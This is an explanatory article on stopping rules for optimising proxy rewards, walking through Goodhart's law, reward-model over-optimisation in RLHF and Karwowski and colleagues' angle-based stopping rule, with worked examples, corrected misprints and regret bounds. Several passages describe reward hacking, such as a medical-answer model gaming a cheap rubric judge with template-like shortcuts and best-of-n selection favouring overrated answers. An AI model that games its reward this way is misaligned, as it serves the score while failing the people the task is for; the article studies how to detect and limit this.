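# Stopping rules for optimising a proxy reward, and the regret guarantees behind them

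## What is a stopping rule for a proxy reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a computer system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is often a proxy reward, meaning a stand-in for what people want. For example, nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer to a medical question", so developers train against something a machine can compute, such as a checklist or a learned model of human ratings. The true reward is what people actually want, and they usually cannot observe it during training. A stopping rule for a proxy reward limits how far an optimiser may raise the proxy, in the hope of stopping before the true reward starts to fall.

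The usual explanation for such a fall is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the example of a student. Knowing a subject and passing an exam in it normally go together, but a student under enough pressure to pass may cheat, which raises marks without improving understanding. As an invented example, suppose a student's practice marks go from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 over four weeks. The student's knowledge, which only a long private interview could measure, goes from 50 to 60, 65, 60 and 50, because after week 2 the student spends the time on exam tricks and forgets older material. Someone who saw only the marks would think the student had made steady progress for all four weeks.

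Language models show the same pattern in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A cheap language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, two judges graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 health questions. One was the training judge, and the other was a stronger model that cost about twenty times as much and had no part in the training. At first both scores rose. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The drop was larger in a parallel run on science questions, where the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and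 had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

The stronger judge can also be wrong, as Yang and colleagues point out. A constant bias would shift its curve up or down without changing its shape, so it cannot explain the fall, but errors that change as the model changes could. They therefore examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the answers had changed, and found template-like shortcuts. If the stronger judge is roughly right, stopping at step 240 would have saved 360 steps of training and kept about three points on the medical questions, and stopping at the peak on the science questions would have kept more than twenty.

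### The basic terms

A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. A policy's true or proxy reward is the average of that reward over the outputs the policy produces.

True reward is an idealisation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that researchers approximate it with independent tests, expert review or some other imperfect instrument, and asks them to state which one they used. Many experiments use a gold reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with one fixed model so that they could measure the "true" reward, which nobody can do in ordinary training.

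A reward model is a proxy reward learned from human judgements. It is trained on thousands of pairs of answers, each marked with the answer people preferred, to give higher scores to the preferred kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model by sampling answers and scoring them with the reward model.

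The model that enters the last of these steps is the reference policy. Developers track how far training has moved away from it with the KL divergence, which for a trained policy $P$ and a reference policy $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the trained policy gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. At 99% it is about 0.64, and if training changes nothing it is zero. Standard RLHF subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the proxy reward, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The penalty discourages drift, but someone still has to decide how much drift to allow.

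The turning point is the value of the proxy, or the amount of optimisation, beyond which true reward falls. For the student it is a mark of 70, in week 2. The Goodhart drop is the true reward lost between the best point of a run and its end, which here is 65 minus 50, or 15 points of knowledge. Regret is the true reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy obtained. If the best possible course of study would have brought the student's knowledge to 85, the regret in week 4 is 35. Stopping in week 2 removes the drop but still leaves a regret of 20, because knowledge peaked at 65 in this run.

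### The rise and the fall

Suppose we plot the proxy reward and the true reward against the amount of optimisation. The two curves start together and rise at first. The proxy reward keeps rising, though it may flatten, while the true reward peaks and then falls. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to the data used to train the reward model. Early in the policy's training, its outputs resemble that data, and high scores go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the data, where length or an authoritative tone alone can produce a high score.

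Over-optimisation is a different failure from overfitting, though the curves look alike. Lambert distinguishes them by how the model does on new examples of the same task. An overfitted model does badly on them despite doing well on its training examples. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy was the wrong target.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall as the proxy is optimised. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of outputs is perfect, so picking outputs by score does no systematic harm. Karwowski and colleagues (2023) sampled small artificial worlds (grid mazes, random decision problems and trees) with many pairs of true and proxy rewards, and found that the true reward dropped in 19.3% of cases. Some proxies do harm from the outset.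 *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model through a run of 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%. Accuracy may have risen briefly before measurements began at step 15, but the earliest of the three measured stopping points was the best. The KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01, so staying close to the reference policy does not guarantee that optimising the proxy is safe.

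Choosing when to stop is hard because only the true reward turns down, and nobody can observe it. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model. Let $\theta$ be the amount of optimisation, let the proxy be $1-e^{-\theta}$, and let the true reward be the proxy minus an error that grows steadily, $c\theta$. As $\theta$ increases, the proxy grows at rate $e^{-\theta}$ and the error at rate $c$. True reward peaks where the two rates are equal, at $\theta=-\ln c$. With $c=0.15$ that is about 1.90, which training reaches near step 10 with a true reward of 0.565. By step 60 the proxy has risen from 0.847 to 0.969, but the true reward has fallen to 0.449.

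Ordinary early stopping halts training once a monitored number has failed to improve for several checks in a row. In 400 noisy simulations of this toy example, applying the rule to the true reward halted training at step 9.2 on average, with a true reward of 0.560. Applying it to the proxy halted training at step 19.0, with a true reward of 0.547. The difference is small only because this proxy flattens soon after the true reward peaks, and noise then triggers the rule. The rubric scores on medical questions kept rising well after step 240, so those scores alone would have given no reason to halt there.

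### What a rule can fix

The most direct kind of rule determines when to stop the whole run. It may set the number of steps or apply a test at each step. Karwowski and colleagues, for example, stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold that depends on an assumed bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A limit on total KL divergence has a similar effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call such a limit the consensus recipe against over-optimisation and study how large it should be for a given amount of preference data.

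Another kind of rule caps each component of a composite reward separately. Suppose a chatbot's reward adds a politeness score to a relevance score. Politeness may pass its turning point, with the bot apologising in every sentence, while relevance still has room to improve. Stopping then forfeits the gains in relevance, but continuing makes the apologies worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) address the difficulty of weighting the components of such rewards. Their method adjusts the weights during training to keep each component, as they put it, in the range where it is an effective proxy. That range has to be found before the caps can be set. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applies the idea to a single reward model, found the turning point by training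 without a KL penalty and plotting the results against a gold model, so setting the cap required already having the gold model.

A stopping rule can also limit selection, which needs no training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, so the rule limits $n$ instead of the number of training steps. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, a bound that Wahi quotes from earlier work. The bound is about 0.64 for four answers and 3.62 for a hundred. The highest-scoring of a hundred answers is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated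 the item's value.

A hacking threshold is the setting past which true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n and some related methods, true reward provably either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, under certain conditions. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Having at most one turn makes the search for the best $n$ manageable, but this tuning method still needs a sample of answers with true-reward scores.

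### What a rule can guarantee

Papers on stopping rules offer several guarantees that are easy to confuse. Suppose the student's marks are consistent with two cases. In case A, knowledge peaks and then falls, as before. In case B, the exam was a reasonably good test all along.

| Week | Exam mark (proxy) | Knowledge, case A | Knowledge, case B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
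| 1 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 74 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 50 | 82 | 50 |

One possible claim is that true reward never falls during the run. Stopping in week 2 satisfies this claim in both cases. But stopping in week 0, before the student has studied at all, also satisfies it, so the claim is weak on its own.

A different claim is that the final policy has the best worst case of any on this run. The worst case for each week is the lowest true reward among the possibilities still open, and it is highest in week 2, at 65. If case B is true, the student gives up 16 points by not continuing to week 4, but the claim still holds because it concerns only the worst case. The claim also allows true reward to fall along the way. For example, in one step, true reward might go from 70 to 66 under one candidate and from 50 to 60 under the other. This criterion favours the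 step because the worst case rises from 50 to 60, but true reward falls if the first candidate is correct.

The remaining claim is that regret stays below a stated number. Regret compares the policy obtained with the best possible policy, which the run may never reach. If the best attainable knowledge is 85, a guarantee that regret is at most 30 holds in week 3 of case A, where regret is 25, even though knowledge has already dropped from 65 to 60. Never starting would break the guarantee, because regret would be 35. Karwowski and colleagues prove a result of each kind, under different conditions. Their worst-case claim, for instance, requires that the proxy's gain per unit of change shrink as training proceeds. They say that where this condition fails, the rule still prevents the decline but may stop at a poor point.

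Cases A and B have the same exam marks, so somebody who sees only the marks cannot tell the cases apart in week 2 or week 4. Every guarantee, except the trivial one from not training at all, therefore rests on an assumption about how the proxy and the true reward are related, and this assumption cannot be inferred from the proxy's record alone. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the two rewards are further apart than the assumed bound, the result can in the worst case be as bad as optimising with no stopping rule. A stopping rule is therefore only as good as its assumption, so we need to ask how much true reward the assumption protects and whether anyone can check it without observing the true reward.

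## How does a bound on the distance between the two rewards tell training when to stop?

Karwowski and colleagues represent policies as points and rewards as vectors, and measure the distance between a proxy and the true reward as the angle between their vectors. Developers who know that this angle is at most some value $\theta$ can use this geometry to test each training step with the proxy alone. A step passes if it cannot lower any possible true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy. Training stops before the first step that fails, because that step would lower at least one of those rewards.

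In an invented example, a chatbot has three ready-made replies to a single prompt: a long answer, a short answer and a refusal. The proxy reward scores them 1, 0.6 and 0, but people slightly prefer the short answer, so the true rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0. Training starts from a policy that gives each reply a third of the time.

### Policies as points

With one prompt and one choice, a policy is a list of three probabilities. If the chatbot gives the long answer half the time, gives the short answer 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, its proxy reward is $0.5\times1+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0=0.68$. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the dot product of the list of probabilities and the list of proxy rewards.

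Most reinforcement learning problems involve a series of choices, each of which affects later situations. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for which state follows when the system takes a given action. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a reward $t$ steps ahead a weight of $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the discounted total of its rewards, averaged over the possible sequences of states and actions.

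The dot product still works here if we replace the probabilities with the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, and takes the first action 70% of the time for ever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weights $1+0.9+0.81+\dots$ add up to 10, so the occupancy measure is $(7,3)$. If the two actions earn 2 and 1, the return is $7\times2+3\times1=17$. That matches a direct calculation, since the machine earns 1.7 per step on average and the weights sum to 10. In general, the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$ is

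$$J_R(\pi)=\eta^{\pi}\cdot R.$$

The occupancy measure $\eta$ captures everything complicated about the environment, and the reward enters only through a dot product with $\eta$. The chatbot makes a single choice, so its occupancy measure is its three probabilities.

The entries of an occupancy measure cannot be negative, and the entries for each state must add up to the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from earlier steps. These conditions are linear, so the possible occupancy measures fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, such as a polygon in two dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues show that this polytope is the smallest shape without dents that contains the occupancy measures of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the polytope has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions.

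For the chatbot, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always give the long answer, always give the short answer and always refuse. A policy lies on a side of the triangle if it never gives one of the three replies. Likewise, a policy on a face of a larger polytope never takes a certain action in a certain state, or never reaches that state.

### Why true reward can fall after a bend

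Steepest ascent is an idealised form of training that always moves in the direction that raises the reward fastest per unit of distance while staying inside the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues take the idea from linear programming, the study of how to maximise linear functions over polytopes. *The Steepest Descent Gravitational Method for Linear Programming* (Chang and Murty, 1989) describes the downhill version as a heavy drop of liquid inside a closed container. The drop falls straight down until it hits a wall, rolls along that wall until another blocks it, and comes to rest at the lowest point it can reach.

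The proxy in the chatbot example is the arrow $(1,0.6,0)$. The chatbot cannot make all three replies more likely at once, because their probabilities must add up to 1. Subtracting the average score, 0.533, from each entry gives the projected proxy, $(0.467,0.067,-0.533)$, which is the part of the arrow that training can follow. Its length is 0.712. Training therefore begins by making the long answer more likely, the short answer slightly more likely, and refusals less likely.

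The probability of a refusal reaches zero at $(0.625,0.375,0)$, where the path meets a side of the triangle. The part of the arrow that points through the side then has no effect, which leaves $(0.2,-0.2,0)$. The path therefore bends, and training replaces short answers with long ones until only long answers are left.

| Point on the path | Long, short, refusal | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy gain per unit of distance on the way there |
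|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.633 | – |
| Bend | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.850 | 0.9375 | 0.712 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.283 |

True reward rises on the first leg and falls on the second. Both rewards give refusals low scores, so training improves both as long as there are refusals to remove. Once the refusals are gone, the proxy can rise only if long answers replace short ones, which lowers the true reward.

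The same thing can happen in larger problems. In the interior of the polytope, training moves straight along the projected proxy, so true reward must rise if the angle between the two projected rewards is below 90°. At a face, the path turns away from the proxy's direction, and moving along the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues note that this requires the angle between the two rewards to exceed the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In the triangle, the first angle is 28.6° and the second is 23.4°.

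True reward can still rise when the angle is large enough to allow a fall. If people's true scores had been 1, 0.1 and 0, the angle would have been slightly larger, at 31.4°, but true reward would have risen from 0.367 to 0.663 at the bend and to 1 at the end, because people would also have preferred the long answer. The angle measures how far the true reward's arrow lies from the proxy's, but not on which side.

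Karwowski and colleagues also give a small example with two states and two actions, whose polytope is a flat polygon. They train policies on two proxies. On the more distant one, the true reward rises at first, but the path then deflects at the polygon's edge towards a different corner, and the true reward falls. (Their text describes this proxy as the closer of the two, but in their reward table the other proxy is midway between it and the true reward.)

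### The angle between two rewards

The projected angle is the angle between two reward functions after removing the parts that make no difference to how policies rank. If $M$ is the operation that removes those parts, then

$$\cos(\text{angle})=\frac{MR_0\cdot MR_1}{\lVert MR_0\rVert\,\lVert MR_1\rVert},$$

where $R_0$ is the true reward, $R_1$ is the proxy and the double bars stand for length. In the chatbot example, the projected true reward is $(0.267,0.367,-0.633)$. The cosine is $0.487/(0.779\times0.712)$, or about 0.878, which gives the angle of 28.6°.

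The projection is necessary because two rewards can have different values and still rank policies the same way. Suppose we add 10 points to the proxy score of every reply, giving 11, 10.6 and 10. Every policy gains 10 points, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the angle between the original list and the new one is 35.4° before projection. It is zero afterwards because projection makes the two lists identical. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the projected angle is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

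In problems with several states, the projection also removes potential shaping. This adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the starting state's number is left, and no policy can change the starting state. In the discussion under a blog post by Karwowski and colleagues, one of them points out that two rewards have the same projection exactly when they differ by a shaping term of this kind.

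Without the projection, the angle between the chatbot's two rewards is only 17.0°. Developers who used that angle as their bound would have let training continue past the bend, and true reward would have dropped from 0.9375 to 0.9.

### A test for one step

The central result in the paper, Theorem 1, concerns any two policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. Some true reward within angle $\theta$ of the proxy is lower at $\pi_B$ than at $\pi_A$ if and only if

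$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_B)-J_{R_1}(\pi_A)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_B}-\eta^{\pi_A}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_1\rVert.$$

The left side of the inequality is the gain rate, which is the proxy's gain divided by the distance between the two occupancy measures. The right side is a threshold that depends only on the proxy and the assumed bound, so checking the inequality doesn't require observing the true reward.

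To prove the theorem, let $d=\eta^{\pi_B}-\eta^{\pi_A}$ be the move from the first policy to the second, and let $\beta$ be the angle between $d$ and the projected proxy. The proxy's gain is $d\cdot R_1$. The move runs along the polytope, so the parts of $R_1$ that the projection removes add nothing to this product. The gain is therefore $\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert MR_1\rVert\cos\beta$, and the gain rate is $\lVert MR_1\rVert\cos\beta$. If we cancel the length of the projected proxy from both sides, the inequality becomes

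$$\cos\beta<\sin\theta.$$

For $\theta$ up to 90°, $\sin\theta$ equals $\cos(90^\circ-\theta)$, and a smaller cosine means a larger angle, so the inequality holds exactly when $\beta+\theta>90^\circ$. By the same reasoning, a true reward falls exactly when its projected arrow is more than 90° from the move.

Suppose first that $\beta+\theta$ is at most 90°. The proxy's arrow is at an angle $\beta$ to the move, and the true reward's arrow is at most $\theta$ from the proxy's. The true reward's arrow is therefore at most $\beta+\theta$ from the move. Since this is at most 90°, the move does not lower the true reward.

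Now suppose that $\beta+\theta$ exceeds 90°. If $\beta$ alone exceeds 90°, the proxy falls, and the true reward might be identical to the proxy, so at least one possible true reward falls. If $\beta$ is 90° or less, rotating the proxy's arrow by $\theta$ directly away from the move gives a possible true reward, because the rotated arrow is within $\theta$ of the proxy. The rotated arrow makes an angle of $\beta+\theta$ with the move, which is more than 90°, so this true reward falls and the proof is complete.

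On the chatbot's first leg, training moves straight along the projected proxy. The gain rate is 0.712, the full length of the projected proxy, so the step passes for every $\theta$ up to 90°. On the second leg, the gain rate is 0.283. The step fails if this is below the threshold $0.712\sin\theta$, which happens when $\theta$ exceeds about 23.4°. With a bound of 20°, the threshold is 0.243, so training continues to the long answer. With a bound of 28.6°, the threshold is 0.341, so training stops at the bend, where the true reward is 0.9375.

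The theorem holds only for angles up to 90°, although Karwowski and colleagues state it for angles up to 180°. The sine rises until 90° and then falls, so $\sin150^\circ$ equals $\sin30^\circ$. Developers who allowed for an angle of 150° would therefore get the same threshold as developers who were sure that the angle was at most 30°, even though their true reward might point almost directly away from the proxy. At 180° the threshold is zero, so the rule allows every step that raises the proxy. But the true reward could then be the exact opposite of the proxy, in which case each of those steps would lower it. No step is safe when the angle is above 90°, because $\beta+\theta$ then exceeds 90° for every step.

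The theorem applies to any pair of policies, however far apart they are and whatever algorithm produced them, but widely spaced checks can miss a decline. Between the chatbot's first policy and its last, the proxy gains 0.467 over a distance of 0.816, a gain rate of 0.572. That rate passes the test for any bound up to about 53.4°. With the true bound of 28.6°, somebody who compared only these two policies would correctly conclude that the last is at least as good as the first, but would not learn that a policy between them was better than both.

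### From one step to a whole run

Corollary 1 turns the test into a stopping rule. An optimiser produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$, and training stops at the first $\pi_i$ for which the step to $\pi_{i+1}$ fails the test. Every earlier step passed, so none lowered any true reward within $\theta$ of the proxy. If the bound is right, the true reward therefore never declines before training stops, whatever path the optimiser took.

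Karwowski and colleagues also claim that $\pi_i$ has the best worst case of any policy in the sequence across all candidate true rewards within $\theta$ of the proxy. The comparison scales these candidates to the same projected length, because multiplying a candidate by a large number would otherwise make its losses look bigger without changing which policies it favours.

This second claim requires the optimisation to be concave, meaning that the gain rate shrinks from each step to the next. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the gain rates of three equally long steps are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6. The rule stops after the first step because the second step's gain rate is below the threshold. But the third step would have passed, and it might have added more under every candidate than the second step could have taken away. This cannot happen when the optimisation is concave, because every step after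 a failed one also fails.

Steepest ascent always produces a concave path. Suppose that one leg had a higher gain rate than the leg before it. The polytope has no dents, so training could have gone straight from the start of the first leg to the end of the second. This shortcut would gain as much as the two legs together over a shorter distance, so its gain rate would be higher than the first leg's. But steepest ascent had already chosen the available direction with the highest gain rate at that point, so no such shortcut can exist. The chatbot's rates fall as expected, from 0.712 to 0.283. The danger grows as training goes on because a lower gain rate means that the path has bent further away from the proxy's arrow, and more of the possible true rewards can then fall.

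Neither version of the paper proves the corollary, and concavity is not enough to establish the worst-case claim. This is because a failed test shows only that some candidate would fall, and the worst case might belong to a different candidate that is still rising.

In a second invented example, the rule stops even though continuing would improve the worst case. A chatbot has four possible replies with proxy scores of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. It starts from equal probabilities, and the assumed bound is 11°. Steepest ascent eliminates the fourth reply, then the third, then the second, with gain rates of 0.748, 0.283 and 0.1414 on the three legs. The last rate is below the threshold of 0.1428, so the rule stops before the last leg, with probabilities of two thirds and one third on the first two replies. If each candidate true reward has the same projected length as the proxy, the smallest improvement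 over the starting policy under any candidate is 0.280 where the rule stops and 0.295 at the end of the last leg. The last leg does very slightly lower one of the possible true rewards.

The worst-case claim does hold when a steepest-ascent run that starts in the interior stops at its first bend, as it does in the three-reply example. The path is straight until then, so the candidates at the full angle $\theta$ are tied for the smallest gain. Whichever of them the next leg lowers, the worst case falls too. After an earlier bend, these candidates are no longer tied. The guarantee that true reward does not decline before the stop is therefore more robust than the claim that the stopping point is the best one on the path.

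### The procedure and its misprints

With the inequality the right way round, the procedure for steepest ascent is as follows.

1. Compute the projected proxy and its length. Start from the policy that takes every action equally often, and compute its occupancy measure.
2. Find the direction in which the proxy rises fastest among those that stay inside the polytope. If no direction raises the proxy, stop, because the policy is already the best one for the proxy.
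3. Compute the gain rate in that direction. If it is below $\sin(\theta)$ times the length of the projected proxy, stop.
4. Otherwise, move in that direction until a face blocks the way, and return to step 2.
5. When the procedure stops, convert the occupancy measure back into a policy. The probability of an action in a state is that action's entry divided by the sum of the entries for the state.

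Chang and Murty show how to carry out step 2. Using only the walls that the drop is touching, their method finds the combination of outward pushes that cancels as much of the downward force as possible. The drop then moves in the direction of the remaining force. In the triangle, the wall cancels $(0.267,0.267,-0.533)$ of the projected proxy and leaves $(0.2,-0.2,0)$. This remainder has length 0.283, which is also the gain rate on the second leg.

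The inequality in step 3 of the 2023 preprint's pseudocode is reversed. The loop continues while the gain rate is at or below the threshold, but under Corollary 1 it should stop when the rate is below the threshold. The version that Karwowski and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 has the same error. Copying the loop would produce nearly the opposite of the intended behaviour. In the chatbot example with a bound of 28.6°, it would stop before the first step and return the starting policy, which has a true reward of 0.633. With a looser bound of 45°, which calls for more caution, it would run to the end. Karwowski and colleagues say that their experiments used the criterion from Corollary 1, so the misprint probably did not affect their results.

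The loop also compares the gain rate with the length of the original proxy, although its first line computes the projected proxy, whose length the corollary uses. In the chatbot example, the original proxy has length 1.166 and the projected one 0.712, so the threshold is too high. Even with the inequality corrected, the rule would stop at the bend for any bound above 14.0° and block the first leg for any bound above 37.6°, although that leg is safe up to 90°. Adding 10 points to every score would lower the 37.6° limit to about 2.2°, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

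Three smaller slips matter to anyone who implements the method. The formula for recovering a policy from its occupancy measure contains an extra factor of $1-\gamma$, which would turn the 70% in the earlier machine example into 7%. The definition of the candidate rewards in Corollary 1 sets their projected length to $\theta$, the angle, where the surrounding text makes clear that it means an arbitrary fixed size. And a formula for computing occupancy measures omits the discount factor. If $\Pi$ is the matrix of the policy's action probabilities, $T$ is the matrix of transition probabilities and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, the formula should be

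$$\eta=(I-\gamma\,\Pi T)^{-1}\,\Pi\mu.$$

A computer can easily solve this equation for a small maze. For larger problems, Karwowski and colleagues suggest running the policy many times and counting how often it takes each action in each state, though they warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. For a language model, a state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so nearly all the counts would be zero. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different two-token replies.

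Language-model training may also follow a very different path from steepest ascent. One commenter on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues raises this objection and concludes that the geometric account may not explain why true reward falls in language models. The objection matters less for the stopping test, because Theorem 1 holds for any two policies. But it weakens the geometric account and means gain rates are no longer guaranteed to shrink as training proceeds.

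### What the angle has to cover

In the same discussion, John Wentworth raises another objection, this one about the angle. He argues that in the typical case of Goodhart's law, the proxy works well under ordinary conditions and fails completely once optimisation leads somewhere new, rather than being roughly right everywhere. His example is British officials who paid a bounty for dead snakes to reduce the snake population, after which people began farming snakes to collect the money.

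Suppose people can catch wild snakes, do nothing or breed snakes. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and the bounty pays 1, 0 and 1.5. An official who considered only the first two options would see a perfect proxy, with an angle of zero. With breeding included, the projected angle is about 109°.

One of the paper's authors replied that the projected angle gives every state and action the same weight, whether or not anyone currently takes that action. Two rewards can therefore seem close because they match on everything people do now, and still be far apart by this measure. In that sense the snake bounty does not contradict the theorem, since the two rewards were never close. But it does show how demanding the assumption is, because the bound has to hold for behaviour the system has not yet tried, where developers are least likely to have compared the proxy with what they want. A correct bound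 for the snake bounty would have been above 90°, where no step is safe, so the officials' only safe choice was not to pay people according to this proxy.

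## What does the guarantee promise, and what does stopping cost?

If the bound on the angle is correct, true reward does not decline before training stops, but the final policy may still be poor. Karwowski and colleagues therefore also bound the regret, and they simulated thousands of small environments to measure how much true reward the rule loses.

### A loose limit on regret

Proposition 5 concerns steepest ascent on a proxy at angle $\theta$ to the true reward, with both rewards scaled to length one. If $\pi_\star$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\Omega$ is the polytope, then

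$$J_{R_0}(\pi_\star)-J_{R_0}(\pi_n)\le \operatorname{diameter}(\Omega)-\lVert\eta^{\pi_n}-\eta^{\pi_0}\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The diameter is the greatest distance between any two points of the polytope. When the reward has length one, two policies cannot differ in true reward by more than the distance between them, so training can gain at most the diameter. The second term is meant to be the amount training has already gained.

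In the three-reply chatbot example, the corners of the triangle are $\sqrt2$, or 1.414, apart. Training stops at the bend, 0.445 from the start, and the cosine of the angle is 0.878, so the limit on regret is $1.414-0.445\times0.878$, or about 1.02. To compare this with the actual regret, we divide the true rewards by 0.779, the length of the projected true reward. The regret at the bend is $(1-0.9375)/0.779$, or 0.08, and the range from the worst policy to the best is 1.28. The starting policy has a regret of 0.47, so the limit is more than twice the regret of not training at all.

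The limit can be weaker still in problems with many steps. Where the diameter is hard to compute, Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing it with $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 for a discount factor of 0.99. But if the reward vector has length one, each reward lies between −1 and 1, so every return lies between −100 and 100, and the returns of any two policies already differ by at most 200.

A commenter on the blog post by Karwowski and colleagues cites a different bound, for a policy that fully optimises the proxy. The policy's regret is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference between the proxy and true rewards in any state. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the two never differ by more than 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99, the regret is at most 20 out of a possible 100. The commenter calls this kind of bound "horrible". In this example it is tighter than the bound for early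 stopping, but it requires the proxy to be nearly right in every state.

The proof of Proposition 5 also has a gap. It calculates the gain so far as the distance travelled times $\cos\theta$, which is correct only on the first straight leg, where training moves directly along the projected proxy. At the bend, the formula gives 0.391, which matches the scaled gain in true reward. If training continues until the chatbot always gives the long answer, the distance from the start is 0.816 and the scaled proxy gain is 0.656. The scaled true gain is then only 0.342, but the formula gives 0.717. The limit on regret therefore falls from 1.02 at the bend to 0.70 at the end, while the actual regret rises from 0.08 to 0.13. Developers who used the limit to choose a stopping point would train past the peak in true reward.

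After the first bend, regret can even exceed the limit. Suppose people want only the short answer, so the true rewards for the long answer, the short answer and a third option are 0, 1 and 0, while their proxy scores are 1, 0.9 and 0. The angle is 65.2°, and steepest ascent ends at the long answer. With the projected rewards scaled to length one, the regret there is 1.22, but the formula gives a limit of 1.07.

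The argument can be repaired by separating the distance travelled, $d$, into two parts. One is the scaled proxy gain $g$, which is the movement along the projected proxy. The other is the movement at right angles to it, $\sqrt{d^2-g^2}$, which we can call the sideways distance. The true reward has then risen by at least

$$g\cos\theta-\sqrt{d^2-g^2}\,\sin\theta.$$

Subtracting this from the diameter gives a limit that holds throughout the run. In the original example, the limit is 1.02 at the bend and 1.07 at the end, so it now rises when the true reward falls. It is still far above the actual regret, because the diameter overstates how much there was to gain.

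### The best worst case among all policies

Corollary 1 compares only the policies that one training run passes through. Proposition 4 asks which policy in the entire polytope has the best worst case, again comparing candidate true rewards of the same projected length. If the worst case means the smallest improvement over the starting policy, the answer is the policy that maximises

$$J_{R_1}(\pi)-\tan(\theta)\,\lVert MR_1\rVert\,s(\pi),$$

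where $s(\pi)$ is the sideways distance from the starting policy. This is the repaired formula again, divided by $\cos\theta$. Movement along the projected proxy improves every candidate within $\theta$ of it. Sideways movement harms at least one of them, so the objective charges for it, and the charge rises with the angle. At 45° the weight $\tan\theta$ is 1, and at 80° it is 5.7.

For the chatbot, going from the bend to the long answer raises the proxy by 0.15, but it also increases the sideways distance from 0 to 0.487, which adds a penalty of 0.189 at an angle of 28.6°. The penalty is larger than the gain, so the bend is better. The bend is also better than every other policy in the triangle. The objective is the minimum of a set of linear functions, which makes it concave, so a policy that scores higher than all its neighbours scores higher than every other policy.

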